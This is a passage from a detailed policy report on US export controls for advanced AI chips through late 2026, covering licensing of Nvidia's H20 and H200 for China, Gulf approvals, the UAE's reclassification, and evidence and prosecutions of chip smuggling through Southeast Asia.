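| Exception for manufacturing, Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) | kept |
| Worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule | kept |

Removing ECCN 4E091 ended the rule's only controls on AI models themselves. An American developer no longer needs a licence under that entry to place the weights of its best model in a data centre in Brazil, although it may need one for the chips that run the model.

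The manufacturing exception is more useful now than when BIS wrote it. In January 2025 it exempted factories from a worldwide licence requirement that never came into force, but in November 2026 BIS extended the requirement that is in force to Malaysia and Singapore, where many companies assemble and test chips. The exception lets private companies receive controlled chips without a licence to develop, produce or store them, provided that the final customers are outside Macau and D:5. The receiving company cannot have its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or D:5, and the seller must record how many chips enter and leave each site.

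Some companies face tighter limits after the repeal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the new data-centre control starts at 12 million TPP, less than half of the 26.9 million that the old small-order exemption allowed. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the exemption limited how much computing power one company could buy in a year, whoever its customers were, while the new threshold counts only what a data centre supplies to customers from Macau and D:5 countries.

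## Licence decisions for China and the Gulf states

The list of countries whose buyers needed a licence barely changed between the October 2023 rule and November 2026, because the government never enforced the worldwide rule that came in between. Those buyers' access to chips changed much more. BIS went from refusing Chinese buyers nearly all advanced AI chips to approving more than 879,000. In the Gulf, it approved large orders for chosen companies and later let some of them buy without a licence.

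### The H20, a chip below the thresholds

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule brought the A800 and H800 under control. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the 3A090.b limits for weaker data-centre chips (a TPP of 2,400, or a density of 3.2 for chips with a lower TPP). It therefore did not need a licence as a 3A090 chip.

The H20 did about a seventh as many calculations a second as the H100, which made it a poor chip for training large models, but it could read its memory slightly faster. This made it useful for running trained models. A chip running a model has to read the model's weights from memory for each fragment of text it produces, so memory speed often limits output more than processing speed does.

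On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to Macau or any D:5 country, including China, or to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent there. The requirement came by letter, as in 2022, and also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia said it expected charges of up to $5.5 billion. The text of ECCN 3A090 did not change, so an exporter reading only the control list would have concluded that the chip needed no licence.

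The government changed course that summer. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it that they would grant licences, and in August President Trump confirmed that, in return, Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. Lawyers questioned the arrangement because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement raised little money because Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and Nvidia sold few.

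### The H200 and its conditions

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which the government had stopped Nvidia from selling to China in April 2025.

BIS wrote the new policy into the regulations on 15 January 2026. Applications for China and Macau now receive case-by-case review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900, is within the limits.

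To get this review, the exporter has to certify several things:

- Sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from chips for them.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sale does not breach the rules on military and other prohibited users and uses.
- The buyer will screen its customers and stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.
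- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from each shipment, in the United States, to confirm the chip's performance.

The applicant must also list remote users from China, Macau, Russia, Iran and four other countries.

Two of these conditions protect the supply of chips to American customers. The check on military use relies heavily on the Chinese buyer's own screening. In 2022, BIS justified covering all of China partly on the grounds that military-civil fusion made restricted uses hard to detect. In explaining the January 2026 change, BIS cites American leadership in AI and does not address that problem.

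The new policy covers only exports from the United States. BIS still presumes it will deny a licence to ship an H200 straight from Taiwan to Shenzhen, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States first. They go through the laboratory there, and the government charges a 25 per cent tariff on them as they enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Charging the tariff on import avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

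BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. An application to send H200s to a Tencent data centre in Shenzhen therefore gets a more lenient review than one for a Tencent data centre in Frankfurt. BIS does not explain the difference in the rule. As a result, Chinese companies can expect to obtain H200s lawfully only through exports to China, where the volume limit, testing and tariff apply.

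### What the government approved

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish figures for Nvidia and AMD. The two companies had applied to sell 3.4 million AI chips to Chinese customers, and BIS had approved more than 879,000 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License*, 2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS granted the approvals between December 2025 and May 2026.

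Reuters also reports how many chips BIS approved for each of four buyers. Eastland and Ford's Bloomberg article, *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, compares the approvals with the requests. The row above the total is the remainder.

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 |
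| BYD, a maker of electric vehicles | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| All others | about 2,250,000 | about 607,000 |
| Total | 3,400,000 | about 879,000 |

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that the companies requested, so the review restricted volume. The approved total of 879,000 was still large relative to the shipment limit, which was half the number of the same products shipped to American customers. To deliver every approved chip, Nvidia and AMD would have needed to ship about 1.76 million to American customers (879,000 ÷ 0.5).

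The four named buyers received 31 per cent of the approvals, and all four are now on a list of companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing" and doubted that the Commerce Department had done a serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The department replied that the January rule had added significant security requirements.

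The criticism is weaker for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, which Eastland and Ford report were not formally on the list when BIS approved the sales. The Pentagon had added them in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and restored them in June. But officials could already see from the February version what the Pentagon thought of them, and Tencent had been on the list since January 2025.

The approval of a smaller buyer, New Matrix, raises more basic doubts about the vetting. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* (2026) describes a New York Times investigation of the company, which BIS had cleared to receive H200s. Reporters found its listed address, in an industrial park near Beijing, empty, and the park's property managers had no record of it. Chinese corporate records linked its owners to a private equity firm under US restrictions,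 and two analysts suspected that it was a front. These findings suggest that officials had not established who would use the chips, which is the main purpose of case-by-case review, though they do not prove that the chips would have gone to a prohibited user.

Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three unnamed people in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Nvidia has said the review took more than half a year and the approvals came with strict conditions. Both accounts could be true if officials hurried the last stage of a slow review.

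### What China received

Few of these chips had reached China by mid-2026. In May, about ten Chinese companies had permission to buy the H200 but none had received any, according to Outlook India, citing Reuters. On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

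By then the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted imports of the H200 while encouraging technology companies to use domestic processors. The first deliveries went through in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

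Nvidia's revenue from China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, about 2.2 per cent of its data-centre revenue, up from less than 1 per cent in the previous quarter. Eastland and Ford attribute the whole sum to the H200, but Financial Express points out that Nvidia's figure covers all its licensed Hopper-generation chips, including the H200.

Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Financial Express, and several large internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000. Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion cannot include all 600,000, because that would mean $4,000 a chip, a small fraction of what a data-centre processor costs. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the estimate is too high.

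Hong Kong is part of China under the EAR, so BIS treats a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as having already reached China. The chip has not reached mainland developers, though, because Hong Kong has its own customs border and Beijing decides what crosses it. Estimates of how many H200s China has received could therefore differ by hundreds of thousands, depending on whether they include the stock in Hong Kong.

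On 17 November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. It came within a year of the US moving from a policy that allowed almost no sales to China to one that allowed many.

### The dispute over selling to China

Defenders of the sales argue that China will have AI chips either way and that the United States gains if they are American. Kessler said in January that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, told Congress in written remarks on 1 December that a ban on all sales would push China to expand its own chip industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).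 He had earlier argued that Chinese chipmakers sheltered from American competition at home would become stronger abroad. Huang accepted that national security required some limits. He also had a commercial stake in the sales and had valued China's AI market at $50 billion.

The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* says the strongest argument against a ban is that it would give Huawei a protected market. Beijing weakened that argument in 2026 by restricting H200 imports after Washington had agreed to allow them, which gave Huawei some protection regardless of US policy. The argument still has some force, because the requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies wanted far more American processors than their government let in, and a US ban would block those purchases without Beijing having to refuse them.

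Opponents object that each H200 adds to the computing power available in China, for civilian or military use. While Chinese factories cannot make enough AI chips to meet demand, an imported H200 mostly does add to the total, because domestic chips still sell. If Chinese output caught up with demand, imports would begin to replace domestic chips, and Huang's case would be stronger. US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to delay that point, so the case for selling finished chips is weaker if those controls work well.

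The 25 per cent payment does not help either side of this argument, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese military after Nvidia has paid a tariff on it. Critics in Congress want to stop presidents from trading licences for other benefits. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block AI-chip licences for countries such as China, much as it can block arms sales.

### The 2025 agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia

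Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia had needed licences since the October 2023 rule. Although applications carried a presumption of approval, the US government still decided when each large order could go ahead, and the Trump administration used that control in negotiations.

During Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE agreed an AI cooperation framework that included plans for a very large data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. Press reports at the time said the UAE might get up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. This figure was preliminary, not a published quota. The UAE also promised to match its own data-centre building with investment in the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) mentioned this commitment again when it loosened the rules the following year.

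Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up its own AI company, Humain, in the same month. Nvidia announced that it would first supply Humain with 18,000 of its newest chips. In November 2025, when the Saudi crown prince visited Washington, the two governments signed an AI partnership, and the Commerce Department authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. These belong to the Blackwell generation, which the United States would not let Nvidia sell to China.

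A single approval gave one company more computing power than the abandoned worldwide rule's general allocation for that company's whole country. The rule would have allocated 790 million TPP over three years to a middle-tier country, which would cover 35,000 chips only if each had a TPP below about 22,600 (790,000,000 ÷ 35,000). Blackwell data-centre chips are well above that. However, the rule would also have let vetted operators apply for their own allocations.

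The Commerce Department made both approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements. Security had been a particular concern with G42, which had worked with Huawei and other Chinese suppliers before it promised to remove their equipment. The department published few details of the requirements, so the public cannot judge how well they address that concern.

### The Emirates move into A:5

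On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE out of D:3, the group for chemical and biological concerns, and D:4, and into A:5. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) bases the move on defence cooperation, the Emirates' investment of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and their system for controlling sensitive trade. BIS also has an export control officer in the country. The rule gives no figures for diversion through the Emirates, so it offers little evidence on whether their system works for AI chips.

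For many other goods the change was substantial, because the UAE could now use more licence exceptions. Some press coverage described AI chips as licence-free for the country as a whole, which Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips and exempted a list of recipients:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors;
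- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, until 6 April 2027;
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, together with their subsidiaries.

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot use it to order chips for an unlisted Emirati company. The listed American companies can also use the Strategic Trade Authorization exception to obtain other controlled goods, such as thermal cameras to guard their data centres. G42 and Core42 cannot, because their approval covers only AI chips and related items. BIS promised to look favourably on licence applications for MGX, a state-backed Abu Dhabi investment company. Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* names MGX among the firms that benefit, but MGX did not gain licence-free access.

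Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense Department, which reviews ordinary licence applications for these chips, has no stated role. A company on the list can keep buying without a new review of each order, so the decision to add it has much greater consequences than a normal licence.

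BIS expected the whole rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. But a few large operators account for much of the planned demand for AI chips in the Emirates, so this figure may understate the rule's effect on the number of chips.

### The November 2026 rule for the Emirates

In the July change, BIS had amended the regulation to name the UAE in the licence requirement for weaker data-centre chips. For the strongest chips, it had only said in the rule's introduction that it would keep enforcing the requirement there, as Baker McKenzie explains. BIS could do this because the regulations still contained the worldwide licence requirement of January 2025, which it enforced for some countries but not others.

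On 19 November 2026, BIS removed the worldwide requirement, the only rule that required a licence to send an H100 to an ordinary buyer in Dubai. The UAE was no longer in country group D:4, so the country-group test would not have covered the sale. BIS therefore added a requirement for the UAE to the regulation, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved parties. Holland & Knight list this among the rule's new licence requirements. The UAE provision was new, but buyers there had faced the same requirement all along.

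The result depends on who the buyer is, as an order for H100s from seven buyers in the Emirates shows.

| Buyer | Licence needed since 19 November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Defence | no |
| Microsoft subsidiary | no |
| G42 | no, until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | yes, with favourable review |
| State-owned company not on the list | yes, presumption of approval |
| Private company with Emirati owners, not on the list | yes, presumption of approval |
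| Subsidiary of a Shanghai company | yes, presumption of denial |

Germany and the UAE are both in A:5, but only the German company in the earlier examples can buy H100s without being on a list. For AI chips, an unlisted private buyer in Dubai is in the same position as one in Riyadh, although Saudi Arabia is still in D:4. China is in all three D groups that the chip rules use, yet BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips for it. The country groups are still a reasonable guide to whether an exporter is likely to need a licence, provided the exporter also checks for countries named separately. They are a poor guide to how many chips a country will receive, which has depended on the chip, the buyer's standing with the US government and, for China, the country's own import policy.

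Approval in the Emirates also does not override the controls on particular users and uses. G42 is exempt from the destination-based licence requirement, but the data-centre control of November 2026 still applies if it rents out more than 12 million TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. Its exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. By then, G42 and Core42 must either have become American companies or apply for approval like any other Emirati company. The July rule's introduction does not explain why they would have to become American.

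## Evidence that chips reached China through third countries

Most of the public evidence of how chips reached Chinese companies through third countries appeared after BIS widened the licence requirement in October 2023. It concerns three routes: smuggling, purchases by Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, and renting computing power in foreign data centres. Smuggling was illegal throughout, subsidiaries could buy freely in most countries until the headquarters test took effect, and exporters generally treated renting as lawful until November 2026.

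Smuggling is much better documented than lawful leases and purchases, because it leaves indictments, customs records and advertisements, while a lawful deal may leave only a private contract. This does not mean that smuggling supplied the most computing power.

### When smuggling became large

Allen, a technology-policy analyst, said in written testimony to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large operations were smuggling H100s by early 2024. That summer, journalists at The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks, and each gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million.

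The October 2023 rule was therefore a precaution against smuggling, and it probably made smuggling more profitable by leaving Chinese companies fewer legal ways to get good chips. Smuggling also grew after the US government restricted the H20 in April 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025.

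Selling these chips is legal in China, so brokers can advertise them. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, according to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS calls this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can exaggerate their stock.

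### How analysts estimate the total

CNAS estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model covers shell companies that buy small quantities from resellers, and real cloud companies that act as fronts, buying large quantities from manufacturers and sending some of them on to China. CNAS ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, such as the number of fronts and the size of their orders. The median estimate was that smuggled chips made up 10 per cent of the computing power for training AI models that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

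Epoch AI's estimate covers everything up to the end of 2025. It counts in "H100-equivalents", so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations a second as an H100 counts as two. Epoch approached the total from both ends of the trade:

1. **Chips leaving lawful supply chains.** Epoch listed alleged diversions from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced the figure for allegations that might be false or overstated, then raised it for smuggling that nobody had detected.
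2. **Chips on sale in China.** Epoch multiplied the likely number of vendors by the number of chips each might sell in a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling.

| Epoch AI's method | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving lawful supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
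| Both combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

At the combined median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's total AI computing power, and at the top of the range, more than half.

The range is wide largely because no one knows what share of smuggling investigators and journalists have found. Epoch puts that share between 10 and 80 per cent, and the same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10 per cent as at 80. Epoch's central value of 25 per cent draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling.

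Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions on Epoch's list. One is a scheme linked to the server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents), and the other concerns the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed (about 111,000). Prosecutors have since obtained a guilty plea in the Supermicro case. Nobody has established that Megaspeed sent chips to China, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that it sent none.

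Epoch's result is close to the cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents estimated by ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch borrowed several of CNAS's assumptions about vendors in China. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical vendor sells, all three estimates contain the error.

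These estimates support the claim that smuggling was substantial, because even Epoch's lower bound is 290,000 H100-equivalents. They are much less useful for choosing which countries the controls should cover, since none of them breaks down the total by transit country. They also do not show how many of the chips went to military users.

### What prosecutors have alleged

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, long said there was no evidence of diversion and pointed out that AI servers weigh nearly two tons. Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers in 2025 that diversion was "a fact", according to Quartz. Several defendants have since admitted to illegal exports, which settled the question of whether diversion was happening.

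| US case | Goods | Alleged route | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro-linked servers (New York, March 2026) | $2.5 billion bought; at least $510 million sent to China in a few weeks | United States, often Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | one guilty plea; one plea of not guilty; one defendant still at large when charged |
| Earthmade Computer (California, autumn 2026) | more than $300 million of servers | Malaysia and Singapore | owner charged |
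| Operation Gatekeeper (Texas, December 2025) | at least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports | US warehouses to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | one man and his company pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Janford Realtor (Florida, November 2025) | 400 A100s sent; H100 and H200 shipments stopped | Malaysia and Thailand | four people charged |
| California company (March 2026) | millions of dollars of servers | Thailand | three people charged |

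The dollar figures are not comparable, because some include chips that never left the United States or whose final destination is uncertain. In the Operation Gatekeeper case, for example, Epoch uses the plea deal to count only 1,776 H100s as having reached China.

The Supermicro case is the largest. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian company ordered servers in its own name, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Prosecutors say the conspirators then set up thousands of non-working replicas in a warehouse to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a Commerce Department inspection, the conspirators allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto some of the replicas.

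Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other counts (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, the Supermicro co-founder whom prosecutors describe as the scheme's organiser, has pleaded not guilty (Fortune, 2026). Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion of equipment reached China.

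Prosecutors say Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade, used a gap in the country list by telling suppliers that his customers were in Malaysia and Singapore, where the servers could go without a licence. One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, costing about $7.6 million. A packing list showed them going to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Lui's case has not gone to trial.

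A different country list would have made little difference to the smuggling alleged in Operation Gatekeeper, because the smugglers could have mislabeled the chips for any destination. Prosecutors allege that the conspirators bought some chips by claiming they were for customers inside the United States. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers at US warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

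The Florida case was much smaller. The four defendants allegedly used Janford Realtor, a company that never handled any real estate, to buy chips with money wired from China (Justice Department, *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, 2025). The California charges of March 2026 also concern a planned route through Thailand, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, sees a common pattern of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases.

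In February 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud over servers they had allegedly diverted. Prosecutors put the transactions at $390 million. Epoch's list has two Singapore entries that add up to the same sum, $140 million for a man named Li Ming and $250 million for the company Aperia. Epoch equates the two entries with about 15,600 H100s.

### What trade data add

Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand all appear in these cases, and none was subject to the country-group licence requirement at the time, which is good evidence that the October 2023 list missed important transit points. The evidence for Indonesia and Brazil, which BIS added along with the other three in November 2026, is much weaker. None of the five US cases names either country, although the Justice Department says only that the front company in the Supermicro case was in "Southeast Asia", which could include Indonesia.

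Customs figures also suggest that chips reached China through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling could explain the gap, because an exporter in Malaysia who is breaking US law has reason to hide a shipment, while the Chinese importer has little. But customs agencies' figures also differ for innocent reasons, such as recording different countries of origin for the same goods, and not every server contains a restricted chip.

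The missing $3.2 billion would buy about 11,400 servers at the price in the Earthmade order, about $281,000 each. That is about 91,000 H100s at the usual eight to a server. Even if the whole gap in Malaysia's customs records were smuggling, it would account for only about a seventh of Epoch's median estimate of the total.

Records of individual shipments are firmer evidence but cover far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong or mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth $13.4 million in total, or an average of about $268,000 each, roughly the price of one H100 server. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, mostly for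 institutions with ties to the government and the defence industry. BIS did not cover India in 2023 or add it in 2026, although some of the shipments passed through it.

A large share of Nvidia's revenue comes from customers billed in Singapore. Some observers have pointed to this as evidence of diversion, but it is weak evidence because a billing address does not show where a chip went. A multinational company can pay all its invoices through a Singapore office while its servers go straight to data centres in other countries, so the share could be high without any smuggling. The share also leaves out chips that smugglers buy in the United States, as in Operation Gatekeeper.

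Shipments are a better measure than invoices, but they can also be ambiguous. Taiwan's exports of computers to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent from a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of those machines may have gone on to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres, and buyers had reason to stock up before the worldwide licence caps due that May.

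### Subsidiaries and rented computing

There is little public evidence on lawful purchases by Chinese subsidiaries beyond the press reports that BIS cited in 2023. Most such purchases required no license application, so US licensing files did not include them.

The best-documented rental case comes from Malaysia. In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew there with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on advanced Nvidia chips in local data centres and take the finished models home. The plan did not require moving any chips across a border. The Wall Street Journal first reported the trip, and Malaysia's government said it was checking the account, according to Fortune (2025).

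The company had used the same Malaysian data centre before, under a lease signed by a subsidiary registered in Singapore. After Singapore tightened its scrutiny of AI exports, the data centre's operator asked the Chinese company to register a Malaysian company instead, according to Tom's Hardware. The computing continued under a contract in the new company's name.

This case shows that the route worked, but not how many companies used it. Carrying data by hand and setting up local companies made training more complicated than it would have been in China, which suggests that the better hardware was worth the trouble. Epoch's smuggling estimate leaves out rented computing, so Chinese developers have had more access to restricted chips than its total implies.

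### Megaspeed

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company headquartered in Singapore with data centres in the region, could involve any of the three routes. If it sent chips to China, that was smuggling. If a Chinese company ultimately owns it, its purchases needed licences under the headquarters test. If it is independent and only rented computing power to Chinese customers, exporters would generally have considered its business lawful before November 2026.

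C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and The New York Times, describes Megaspeed as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with purchases of $4.6 billion. Megaspeed's assets grew about 90-fold between late 2023 and 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's owners and concluded only that they "may have ties" to China.

The suspicion that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China rests largely on about 50,000 Nvidia chips that are unaccounted for. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Epoch quotes. The rest might have gone to China, or they might have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was no evidence it had shipped chips to China.

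Megaspeed drew much wider attention in autumn 2026, when the New York Times reported that Huang had developed a close relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and that US intelligence agencies had determined she was passing information to Beijing. On 8 November President Trump said that the FBI was investigating. Huang admitted that he had been unfaithful to his wife and apologised to Nvidia's staff. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that national security or its own secrets had been compromised, and its board opened an independent inquiry.

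*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in the wake of multiple affairs* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Huang resigned as president, chief executive and director on 12 November, after reports of a second affair, with an executive who reported to him. Ai Lately, the news site that published Dennis's article, listed him as returning to all three posts on 23 November.

China denied trying to ensnare Huang, and the Associated Press could not independently confirm the newspaper's reports. Megaspeed said the executive had left in August 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Confirms Huang Departure Amid Nvidia Leadership Transition*. Megaspeed also hired a US law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. That count is far more relevant to the smuggling question than the affair, which gives no evidence of where the 50,000 chips are.

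Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of companies suspected of smuggling to China. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, asked why the Commerce Department had done nothing after receiving a classified warning about the company in May 2026 (UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*). The evidence behind the officials' suspicion is not public, and Megaspeed says that it obeys US law.

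### What Malaysia and Singapore did

In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. He formed a task force with the digital minister to tighten the rules, according to Fortune (2025). In July Malaysia began requiring permits for exports of AI chips. Until then, US law had been the main legal barrier to re-exporting H100s from Malaysia to China. The permit requirement gave Malaysian customs officers grounds to stop a shipment if they could identify the chips in it.

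In November 2026 the trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Comparing the two figures is a useful check on whether imported chips are still on site, because chips that have been moved elsewhere no longer draw power there. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them running at full load would need about 35 megawatts, before cooling. Replica servers like those in the Supermicro case would use no power. The check would not show who was renting working chips, and an operator could explain low power use by saying that its chips were idle or not yet installed.

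Singapore has relied more on investigation. Besides the fraud case, it is examining the allegations against Megaspeed. Singapore can prosecute people who deceive suppliers, but unlike a permit requirement, prosecution usually comes after the chips have left.

### BIS's capacity to check

BIS had a small enforcement budget compared with the trade it had to police. CNAS put that budget at about $55 million a year and estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases. According to CNAS, enforcement funding had fallen in real terms even as BIS took on the controls on Russia and on AI chips. BIS's total budget in 2025 was $191 million, and the White House asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for the following year.

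More money would pay for more inspections, but smugglers have learned to prepare for them. Allen describes networks that copied serial numbers from servers already in China and put them on other machines before inspections. CNAS therefore recommended software that would let owners prove their chips were not in China, and a requirement to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip changed hands.

Wider licensing would have let officials question Earthmade's supposed customer in Kuala Lumpur before the 27 servers left. But they would also have had to examine many more honest buyers, and false documents might still have got through, as the doubts about New Matrix suggest they might with exports to China itself.

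In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China illegally (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The maximum sentence for conspiring to violate the export-control law is 20 years.

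## November 2026: five more countries and remote access to chips

By autumn 2026 two gaps in the controls were well known. A locally owned company in Malaysia or Singapore could buy H100s without a licence, and a Chinese company could rent them in most of the world. BIS addressed both in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, released on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. Exporters had 30 days to complete shipments already on their way, and the public has until 19 January 2027 to comment.

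The rule appeared during the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the government's first policy response. But companies had been expecting such a rule, and Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) calls it "long-awaited".

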